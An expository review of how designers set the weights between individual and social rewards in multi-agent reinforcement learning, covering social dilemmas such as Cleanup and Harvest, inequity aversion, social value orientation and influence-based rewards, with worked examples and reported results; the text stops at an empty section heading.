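# Setting the weights between individual and social rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

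## What a reward weight is and why its value matters

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at the same time, so the best policy for each keeps changing as the others change theirs. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) calls this the moving-target problem.

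Designers who train several agents together often give each agent its own reward plus a reward for how the other agents or the whole group are doing. They multiply the second reward by a number, called the reward weight or trade-off coefficient, before adding it to the first. The weight determines how much an agent will give up for the others. The task doesn't specify the weight, so for years researchers found it by trial and error, one game at a time. A value that works in one game can fail in another that looks almost the same.

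### The weighted sum

The standard model for several learners is the Markov game, which has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. Agent i tries to maximise the expected value of r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + …, where r_i(t) is its reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A matrix game, a single table of payoffs, is the special case with one state (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*). In larger games, an agent usually sees only the part of the state near it.

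The reward that the environment itself pays is extrinsic. Whatever the designer or the algorithm adds is intrinsic. An intrinsic reward need not involve anybody else: in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), agents earn 1 for eating an apple and an extra 0.01 for cleaning a river, because without that bonus they had no direct reason to clean. A social reward is an intrinsic reward that does depend on other agents, for instance on their earnings or their reactions. With one such term, the agent learns from

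r = own reward + w × social reward

At w = 0 the agent is selfish. If the social reward is the sum of the other agents' extrinsic rewards, then at w = 1 all agents share the goal of maximizing the collective return, the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode. Experimenters usually report the collective return whatever w they trained with, so that the social reward term cannot inflate the score.

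Papers write this sum in different ways, so the same number can mean different things. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, multiply an agent's own reward by 1 − α and its partner's by α. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) let each player keep a share s of its reward and give away the rest. For two players, w equals α/(1 − α) in the first notation and (1 − s)/s in the second. For example, the partner's reward counts as much as the agent's own when α = 0.5, but only half as much when w = 0.5.

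### Social dilemmas, Cleanup and Harvest

The weight matters most in social dilemmas, games in which each agent can gain by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. For two players, Leibo and colleagues use four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and the players are motivated to defect by greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both. In a Markov game no single move counts as cooperation, so the same inequalities apply to the long-run payoffs of whole policies.

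Much of the research uses two grid games, which *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail for five agents. In one of them, Cleanup, apples worth 1 each grow in an orchard, and waste collects in a river some distance away. New waste appears with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40 per cent of the river. Apple growth slows linearly as the waste builds up and stops at that level. Each episode begins with the waste at that level, so no agent earns anything until one leaves the orchard to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and its benefit goes to whichever agents are in the orchard to collect the apples.

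In Harvest, an apple regrows with a probability that depends on how many other apples lie within a distance of 2: 0.05 per step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. A patch picked bare therefore never recovers. Each agent gains by picking fast, but the group gains if everyone leaves a few apples unpicked until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from another agent and 1 from itself.

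Later versions of these games change the details. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test suite for multi-agent learning, Cleanup has seven players, and the beam removes its target for 50 steps instead of fining it. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster suite of similar games, cuts the three regrowth probabilities in Harvest to 0.025, 0.005 and 0.001. "Cleanup" and "Harvest" therefore each refer to several different games, and a weight tuned on one version may not suit another.

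Guo and colleagues also measured what motivates agents to defect. In their version of Cleanup, the motive is greed. At least three agents must clean before apples grow, but once enough others are cleaning, an agent earns more by picking apples than by cleaning. In the open layout of Harvest, the motive is mainly fear, because one defector who takes the last apple of each patch ruins the harvest for everyone.

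### Lazy agents

A designer who wants to maximize the group's total reward can set w = 1, which gives every agent that total. This removes the conflict of interest, because an agent that shirks lowers its own reward too, but it can make learning harder. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, trained pairs of agents on a single team reward and found that a central learner controlling both often produced one active agent and one "lazy" one. They illustrate the cause with a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. If one player has become the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

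Agents that learn separately from a team reward face a related problem. They are rewarded for things teammates did out of their sight, and they cannot tell this spurious reward from reward for their own actions. The problem is worse in larger groups. With seven agents in Cleanup, most of the apples counted in an agent's reward are unrelated to its last move.

A lazy agent in this sense differs from a free-rider, which defects because defecting raises its own reward. Under a common reward, an idle agent lowers its own reward as much as everyone else's, but noise in the reward hides the loss.

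We would then expect a weight between 0 and 1 to do best in some games, and Guo and colleagues found this. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, at five values of the ratio of an agent's reward for another agent's apple to its reward for its own. This ratio equals w when the social reward is the sum of the others' earnings. The table gives the mean returns and the standard deviation across runs.

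| Game | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 ± 0 | 1260 ± 87 | 1780 ± 340 | 1310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Harvest (open layout) | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |

The runs in the middle of the Cleanup row vary too much to locate the peak exactly, but the fall from 1780 to 970 at full sharing is too large to be chance. At w = 0.25, agents reach about 70 per cent of the best return in Cleanup. The same weight achieves almost nothing in Harvest, where the return keeps rising up to w = 1. Guo and colleagues suggest that some remaining self-interest helps Cleanup agents work out which of their actions led to reward, but they did not test this explanation separately. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern for agents in teams, where a population earned over 30 per cent more when its members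 partly pursued personal or subgroup goals than when everyone shared one goal.

Too little sharing can be just as damaging, even among agents with a common task. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) uses a cooking game in which only one of two chefs can supply the ingredients. When intermediate rewards went only to the chef who acted, with the reward terms and the team total unchanged, usable deliveries of ingredients fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode and the return dropped to 0.4.

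Lazy agents have also appeared among language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs in which one agent plans, the other carries out the reasoning, and both share one reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often returned blanks or copied the first, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.0 to 74.4. This was partly because a normalising term in the training objective favoured shorter exchanges. Removing the term reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

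A team can still learn a good deal from a common reward alone (w = 1). *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents on one collective reward, with no estimate of any member's contribution, and average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The higher average does not rule out that some members were idle.

### A worked example

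The Prisoner's Dilemma is small enough to show exactly what the weight does. Let the payoffs be T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and let each player add w times the other's payoff to its own. A player then faces these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 0 + 5w |
| Defect | 5 + 0w | 1 + 1w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3w > 5, or w > 2/3. Against a defector, it is better if 5w > 1 + w, or w > 1/4. Cooperation is dominant, meaning best whatever the other agent does, only if both conditions hold, so w must exceed 2/3.

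Between the two thresholds, the game becomes Chicken. At w = 0.5, for example, a player gets a higher reward by defecting against a cooperator (5 against 4.5) and by cooperating with a defector (2.5 against 1.5). The stable outcomes in pure strategies therefore have one player cooperating and the other defecting. More training will not fix this, because neither player can increase its reward by changing only its own action.

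If the temptation drops from 5 to 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, the conditions become 3 + 3w > 4 and 4w > 1 + w, and both give w > 1/3. A weight of w = 0.5, which failed in the previous game, now makes cooperation dominant. Willis and colleagues, using their own notation, find that the players in this second game can keep at most three quarters of their rewards. They call this largest share the game's self-interest level. It corresponds to w = 1/3, which agrees with the result above.

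In general, w must exceed both (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P). Each fraction is what a player gains by defecting, divided by what the other player loses as a result. Anyone can read these gains and losses off a matrix game's payoff table, but Cleanup has no such table, and its values depend on the map, the number of agents and what the other agents have learned so far.

The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the social term relative to the individual term. Suppose the designer keeps the original game but measures the social term in units ten times smaller, so that the other player's 3 points enter the sum as 30. Cooperating with a cooperator now requires 3 + 30w > 5, and the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/15, or about 0.07. If w stays at 0.5, each player values the other's payoff five times as highly as its own and would give up 4 points for the other to gain 1. Peysakhovich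 and Lerer warn against such weights because an agent with too much concern for others can learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful for the group. Their experiments go no higher than equal concern. Multiplying all rewards by ten, including the player's own, does not change the threshold, and Willis and colleagues prove that the self-interest level is also unaffected.

Such mismatches arise easily. With seven agents, the average of the other six agents' rewards is a sixth of their sum, so w = 0.5 on the sum is the same as w = 3 on the average. The mismatch gets worse when the individual and social terms are different kinds of quantity. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) builds its social term from the logarithms of everyone's payoffs, so it also has to take the logarithm of each agent's own payoff before adding the two makes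 sense.

### Three jobs for one number

Researchers use reward weights for three different purposes, and what makes a value right depends on the purpose.

Sometimes the objective is already fixed, and the weight only helps agents learn to achieve it. In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting, which gives a high reward if both hunt, and foraging, which is safe. Mutual hunting is already an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching to foraging alone. Learners still tend to end up foraging, because a little doubt about the partner makes the safe choice look better. Peysakhovich and Lerer gave joint hunters 2 points each and foragers 1. If a lone hunter loses 2, a selfish player should hunt only when it expects its partner to hunt with probability above 0.75. If the player weights its partner's reward equally with its own, this threshold falls to 0.375, which makes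 mutual hunting easier to reach.

A designer can remove a weight of this kind once it has served its purpose. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the developers of Kimi K2.5, a language model, reduced two auxiliary reward weights to zero during training. While the extra reward is present, it can still steer training toward the wrong policy. Sunehag and colleagues note that only a small class of added rewards, the best known being potential-based shaping, is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

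The most helpful weight can also differ between agents. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a two-agent game with a fixed team return and two guiding objectives. If both agents must use the same weights, the best choice yields −25/16, while giving each agent suitable weights of its own yields −24/16. When the two agents swap those weights, learning stalls at −28/16, so the gain depends on which agent has which weights, not just on the weights being different.

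In the Prisoner's Dilemma the weight has a different purpose, which is to change which outcomes are stable. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium among selfish players, and helping them learn does not make it one. The designer cannot remove the weight at the end of training, because agents that keep learning would have an incentive to defect again. The designer also has to choose how much stability to require. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) uses the smallest share of the total welfare that makes at least one socially optimal outcome an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be dominant, so that a player still does best by cooperating even if it doubts that the others will.

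The last purpose of a reward weight is to state how much each party's welfare should count. Sweeping over w and keeping the value with the highest collective return assumes that a point is worth the same whoever receives it. Xu and colleagues reject that assumption because the largest total can depend on extreme sacrifices by one agent. Their agents maximise a weighted sum of logarithms, which makes a gain count for more when it goes to an agent that has little. This also changes the weight at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma, with one point added to every payoff so that no logarithm is undefined, that weight is about 0.29 in their version, compared with 0.67 for plain payoffs.

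Members of a team can also disagree. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey, gives the example of players who share the rewards from a quest but care to different degrees about experience points, currency and gear. No experiment can find the correct weights for such a group, because the weights are part of what defines success. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this question from learning. Somebody outside the system specifies the team's trade-off, and the agents then learn individual weights that help them achieve it.

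In practice, one coefficient often serves several purposes. In Guo and colleagues' Cleanup, the return is zero at w = 0 because no agent has a reason to clean, which is a stability problem. The decline in return above w = 0.5 looks like a learning problem, since the agents' interests fully coincide at w = 1. The same coefficient has to address both problems, which is a large part of why theory seldom predicts its value.

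### What a sweep costs

The usual method is to run a sweep, which means training the agents repeatedly with different settings and keeping the one that scores best. Results vary from run to run, so each setting needs several random seeds. With k candidate values for each of m coefficients and n seeds per setting, a full sweep takes n × k^m training runs. Five values and three seeds make 15 runs for one coefficient, 75 for two and 375 for three. If each of seven agents may have its own weight, five candidate values per weight make 78,125 runs even with one seed per combination.

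Guo and colleagues report training times that we can use to estimate how long these sweeps would take. A billion steps of Coins, one of their simplest games, take up to 3 hours in their software and about 150 hours in Melting Pot 2.0 with a common training library. If the runs are done one after another, sweeps over one, two and three coefficients would take about 2, 9 and 47 days in their software. In Melting Pot, they would take three months, fifteen months and more than six years.

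Researchers therefore test only some of the possible combinations. Guo and colleagues had to tune a method with two settings, a target for how rewards should be divided and a weight on missing it. They fixed the target and swept the weight, then swept the target at the weight they had chosen. With five values each, this takes ten combinations instead of 25, but it finds the best pair only if the best weight does not depend on the target. A search can also miss the best values if its range is too narrow. In Hughes and colleagues' sweep of two coefficients, the best values differed by a factor of 100, so searching one narrow range would have missed at least one of them. The result holds for the game in which the sweep was run, and changing the temptation payoff by as little as one point can require a new sweep.

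## Weights borrowed from human fairness: inequity aversion and social value orientation

People cooperate in many situations where selfish learning agents fail to, and economists were measuring how much people care about each other's earnings long before researchers trained agents in Cleanup. If those measurements carried over to agents, designers could use them to set the reward weights instead of running sweeps. With this in mind, researchers have borrowed two models of human preferences, inequity aversion from economics and social value orientation from psychology. Both models provided a formula for the social reward, but researchers still had to run sweeps to find the weights.

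### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, including outcomes that favour them. If n players earn x_1, …, x_n, player i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where the sums run over the other players j. The coefficient α sets how much the player minds earning less than others (envy), and β how much it minds earning more (guilt). Suppose a player earns 4 while four others earn 10, 6, 4 and 0. It is behind by 2 on average and ahead by 1 on average, so its utility is 4 − 2α − β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this comes to 2.75.

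Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind will pay a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

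The weight w on another player's reward is positive, at β/(1 − β), when a player is ahead and negative, at −α/(1 + α), when the player is behind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator yields a utility of 5 − 5β, so mutual cooperation is stable if β exceeds 0.4. But cooperating with a defector yields −5α, which is always worse than the 1 from mutual defection, so no values of α and β make cooperation dominant. At best the game becomes a Stag Hunt, and envy makes cooperation riskier. At β = 0.6, a player does better by cooperating only if they expect the other to cooperate with probability above 0.78 when α = 0.5, and above 0.96 when α = 5.

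Envy can help sustain cooperation when players can punish each other. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a game in which four players can contribute to a common pool, and each dollar contributed pays 50 cents to every player. Without punishment, a single player with β below 0.5 makes zero contributions the only equilibrium. If punishment is cheap enough, a single player with α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 can sustain full contributions from everyone, because that player will pay to fine a free-rider.

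### Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

The utility compares final payoffs, but in a Markov game agents earn their rewards at different times. If agents compared rewards step by step, every apple would create an inequality for one step and then be forgotten. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed reward traces. Agent i's trace is

e_i(t) = γλ × e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ is an additional parameter that sets how fast old rewards fade. At each step, the agent receives its own reward minus the two inequality penalties, calculated from the traces. It can also see every other agent's trace.

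λ affects the size of the penalties as well as the length of the memory. Suppose γλ = 0.95 and one agent picks an apple while nobody else earns anything. Its lead starts at 1 and shrinks by 5 per cent per step, adding up to 20 over time. At β = 0.05, the total penalty is 1, which cancels the apple's whole value if we ignore discounting. At γλ = 0.9, the same β would cancel only half of it, so we need to know λ to interpret a value of β.

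Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, a learning algorithm in which many copies of an agent, 24 in this case, play in parallel. Their sweep gave the strongest results at α = 5 and β = 0.05. The paper's theoretical appendix swaps α and β. They then studied guilt and envy separately and found that each worked in a different game.

Guilt, or aversion to being ahead, helped in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the collective return was high. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. Envy did not help, since fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) also describes guilt as leading agents to share work that benefits everyone.

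In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt, and one envious agent among five was enough. It immediately fined agents that picked too much, and the others learned to hold back, but the fines wasted a great deal of the group's reward. Guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to a noisy signal, since the effect of leaving an apple unpicked depends on the changing arrangement of the apples nearby.

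The number of inequity-averse agents needed fits Fehr and Schmidt's analysis fairly well. One enforcer can discipline a group, but guilty agents are easy to exploit. Guilt worked in Cleanup only when most or all of the group had it. The fit is imperfect because envy achieved nothing in Cleanup, even though agents can fine each other there too.

To test why the penalties work, Hughes and colleagues also delayed the intrinsic reward. This removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest. They conclude that inequity aversion helps agents connect actions with distant consequences, because the penalty for being ahead arrives immediately, before the harm from overpicking. This suggests that α and β partly serve as learning aids. They may still change the incentives too, and the experiment can't rule this out, since agents may also fail to respond to a real incentive that arrives too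 late to learn from.

### Comparison with human values

Fehr and Schmidt inferred a distribution of α and β from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A player with coefficient α should reject any share below α/(1 + 2α), so Fehr and Schmidt estimated α from the rejections. They assigned 30 per cent of people α = 0, 30 per cent α = 0.5, 30 per cent α = 1 and 10 per cent α = 4. For β, they assigned 30 per cent a value of 0, 30 per cent a value of 0.25 and 40 per cent a value of 0.6.

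Much more data has become available since then. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates from 40 articles. The table compares the average estimates with the values from the sweep.

| | α (envy) | β (guilt) |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt, mean of the assumed distribution | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, weighted average | 0.47 | 0.33 |
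| Nunnari and Pozzi, raw mean from games against others | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, raw mean from individual choices | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Hughes and colleagues, best in sweep | 5 | 0.05 |

The swept α of 5 is about ten times the human average and above the highest estimate in the meta-analysis, 4.5. The swept β is below the lower quartile of 0.12. Each estimate summarises a group of subjects, so some individuals may well have an α of 5, but it isn't a typical value.

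The human values are not settled either. Estimates of α are about five times higher when subjects play against each other than when they choose alone between ways of dividing money, perhaps because they then also reflect a wish to retaliate. Estimates of β are lower when subjects play against each other. About 40 per cent of the α estimates are zero or negative, and in 83 of 140 pairs of estimates α is no larger than β, contrary to what Fehr and Schmidt assumed for individuals.

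### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an intrinsic reward. They define an agent's reward angle as the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by its own. The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others earn everything. Each agent has a target angle and learns from

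r = own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

The target describes the division of rewards the agent prefers, and w sets how much reward the agent will give up to get closer to that division. McKee and colleagues also smooth the rewards, as Hughes and colleagues do, so the designer has to choose the target, w and the amount of smoothing.

For example, an agent that has earned 3 while the others averaged 1 has a reward angle of 18.4°. If its target is 45°, it misses by 26.6°, or 0.46 radians, and at w = 0.2 it pays a penalty of 0.09. If everyone had earned ten times as much, the angle and the penalty would be the same, so the designer would have to raise w tenfold to keep the same balance between reward and penalty. The Fehr–Schmidt coefficients don't need this correction, because gaps in earnings grow in proportion to the earnings.

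McKee and colleagues tested a range of values for w separately in each game, using populations of 20 agents that all had a target of 90°. The best value was 0.2 in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches, and 0.1 in Cleanup. They kept these weights for all later experiments, in which they trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. Agents in uniform populations all had the same target, while targets in mixed populations varied around a mean, with standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. Equality in the table runs from 0, when one agent receives everything, to 1, when all receive the same.

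| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1168 | 0.76 | 1939 | 0.87 |

Uniformly altruistic populations earned a high collective return in HarvestPatch but divided it very unequally. Each agent was rewarded when the others were, but some still had to collect the apples. A few specialised in eating them while most worked for the group. The collective return does not show this inequality, so McKee and colleagues also compared median returns, which were higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup).

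It is less clear that mixing itself caused the improvement. The uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, and the mixed ones had means from 15° to 75°, so the two sets match only at 45°, where mixing made little difference to the return in either game. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, which would have been the natural comparison for the best mixed one. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but had no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

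The target angles affected individual behaviour in the expected direction. In a mixed population with a mean of 75°, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste in Cleanup. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple of a patch alone and kept further away from other agents.

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses the angle to weight the rewards directly. Its agents maximise own reward × cos θ + others' average reward × sin θ, with no separate w or smoothing. This is equivalent to the ordinary weighted sum with w = tan θ, so 45° here means valuing the others' average reward as much as one's own, not wanting equal earnings. The paper's Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the earlier worked example, so the threshold of w = 2/3 becomes an angle of 33.7°. Agents were trained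 at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. In this game they learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what their partner did, as we would expect from the threshold.

They also trained selfish agents against these varied partners, to see whether this would help them play with strangers. In a Stag Hunt, these agents learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, and scored 0.876 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.856 for agents trained with selfish partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they scored lower than the agents trained with selfish partners, 0.738 compared with 0.777. None of their training partners rewarded cooperation or punished defection, so the agents learned to always defect.

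### Results in newer benchmarks

Guo and colleagues included social value orientation in SocialJax and tested it in nine games. The largest of the five target angles, 90°, gave the highest return in every game. In Cleanup, the return was 0.02 at 0°, 51 at 45°, 1060 at 67.5° and 1411 at 90°. But in all three versions of Harvest, agents with some concern for others (22.5° and 45°) earned slightly less than selfish agents (0°).

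Guo and colleagues chose w at 90° and then kept that value for the other angles, which may have favoured 90°. Their listed configuration for Cleanup uses w = 0.5, five times the value McKee and colleagues found best in their own version of the game.

Plain reward sharing did better in both standard games. The best angle earned about a fifth less than the best sharing ratio in Cleanup and about two fifths less in open Harvest. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents in Harvest leave apples for others, and some of those apples go uneaten.

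Inequity aversion is still a common baseline, for example in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) and in work on agents rewarded for influencing others. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) starts from both inequity aversion and social value orientation and adapts them to games in which the agents' positions differ. Equal earnings are a doubtful target in such games. Fehr and Schmidt predicted that if a public good is worth much more to some players than to others, cooperation can become impossible even with punishment.

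### Can human data supply the weights?

Human weights carry over between games, at least for people, which is the best argument for using them. Fehr and Schmidt took their distribution of weights from the ultimatum game, applied it to the contribution game with punishment, and calculated that 61 per cent of random groups of four could sustain full cooperation. In the experiment, about 80 per cent of subjects cooperated fully, which they call roughly consistent with their calculation. Learning agents also reproduce some human behaviour. In a two-player game modelled on experiments in which people give money away, Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents gave up some of their own apples for the other player, while selfish agents did not.

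Human coefficients cannot be used directly in a Markov game. Economists estimate β from final sums of money, while the agents are penalized at every step based on a decaying trace of rewards. With γλ = 0.95, a β of 0.05 already cancels the value of an apple, and the human average of 0.33 would subtract the value of more than six apples for each one the agent picked. The mismatch in the table may partly reflect this difference in units. Correcting for it would reduce the gap for β but widen it for α, which is already above the human estimate. McKee and colleagues had to sweep w in their formula because questionnaires can measure a person's social value orientation angle but do not provide w. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) looks to neuroscience for a guilt reward, but a neural measurement would also need converting into the game's units.

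Human data also describes how people weigh their own rewards against others', and those weights need not maximize collective return. Human weights are a sensible target for agents meant to act like people or predict them, even if they lower the return. This is not a reason to prefer them when the aim is only to maximize collective return.

People also differ, so the data gives a distribution of weights. The designer must then decide how many agents of each kind to include, a mix that Hughes and colleagues list as another hyperparameter. McKee and colleagues suggest using evolutionary search to find the best distribution of angles, and other researchers have used evolution to set the inequity coefficients.

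## Rewarding influence over others, with a different weight for every game

Inequity aversion and social value orientation both need each agent to see what the others earn. Agents that train independently may not have that information, so in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for influencing other agents' actions, a social reward that depends only on what the others do. Collective returns rose in both Cleanup and Harvest, but the best weight on this reward differed in each experiment and each game.

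### How to measure influence

Each agent learns from

r = αe + βc

where e is its extrinsic reward and c is its influence on the others. The weights α and β have nothing to do with the envy and guilt coefficients that Fehr and Schmidt gave the same letters.

Suppose agent k acts first and agent j sees k's action before choosing its own. The calculation starts from the probabilities with which j chooses each of its actions, given what k did. It then replaces k's action with others that k could have taken in the same situation, and works out j's probabilities in each case. The average of these, with each of k's possible actions weighted by how likely k was to take it, describes how j would act if it did not know what k had done. Agent k's influence on j is the distance between this average and j's actual probabilities. With several other agents, c is the sum

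c = Σ KL( p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) )

where a_j and a_k are the two agents' actions and s_j is what j observes. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all actions, and it is zero when the two match.

For example, suppose j heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stands still, and k does each half the time. If j didn't know k's choice, it would head for the orchard half the time. Agent k's influence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37, whichever action it takes. If k moves 90 per cent of the time instead, moving earns k only 0.03 because j already expects that action, while standing still earns 1.24. The average over k's actions drops to 0.15.

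This average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much we learn about one action by observing the other. It is defined as the sum, over k's actions, of each action's probability times the KL divergence above. Agent k can therefore raise its expected influence only if it varies its behaviour and j responds to the variation. Jaques and colleagues expected rewarding influence to make agents coordinate. They reward k for the influence of the action it took rather than for the average, so that k can more easily learn which of its actions had an effect.

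*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that agents earn the influence reward whether or not their effect on others does any good. Mutual information does not depend on whether anybody benefits, so an agent that scares others away with its fining beam can earn the reward too.

Jaques and colleagues first tested the influence reward in a game where one agent starts inside a closed box. The other agent can open the box or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes. The influence reward jumped when the box opened because the trapped agent's behaviour suddenly changed. The released agent could then eat apples too, but the influence reward did not count this benefit.

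### Three experiments

All three main experiments used groups of five agents and the A3C algorithm. The first experiment divided each group into influencers, which acted first and received the influence reward, and ordinary agents, which saw the influencers' actions. Without this division, the influence calculation would be circular, since each agent's action would depend on the other's. The influencers also needed direct access to the other agents' policies during training.

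In one Cleanup group with a single influencer, the influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple. An agent that could not see the apples could tell from these movements whether there were any. Moving and standing still thus served as two signals, although Jaques and colleagues had given the influencer no separate way to send messages.

In the second experiment, the agents have a communication channel. At each step, every agent sends one symbol from a small set, and the others receive it at the next step. Each agent has one policy for acting, which learns only from extrinsic reward, and another for choosing symbols, which learns from αe + βc, where c measures how much the symbol changes the other agents' actions. Listeners can ignore a symbol, and they learn to respond only if doing so increases their reward. This makes harmful influence less likely than in the first experiment.

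The results fit this reasoning. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more open to influence tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Listeners were selective, and a speaker's influence rose above its average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps. Jaques and colleagues caution that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent false signals would lose its influence, which might not happen in a single encounter.

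In the third experiment, agents no longer needed access to each other's policies. Each agent trained an additional network to predict the others' next actions from its own view of the game, and calculated its influence from those predictions. Because the influence now applied to the next step, all five agents could influence each other. The predictions were less reliable for agents out of sight, so only influence on visible agents counted toward the reward.

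The table gives the final collective returns, along with the earlier results for inequity aversion.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat plain A3C in both games. The first two did better than inequity aversion in Harvest and worse in Cleanup, and the third did the reverse. Influence therefore beats inequity aversion in both games only if we choose the version for each game after seeing the results. The third version, the only one that lets agents train independently, closed less than a fifth of the gap between plain A3C and basic influence in Harvest.

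### The winning settings

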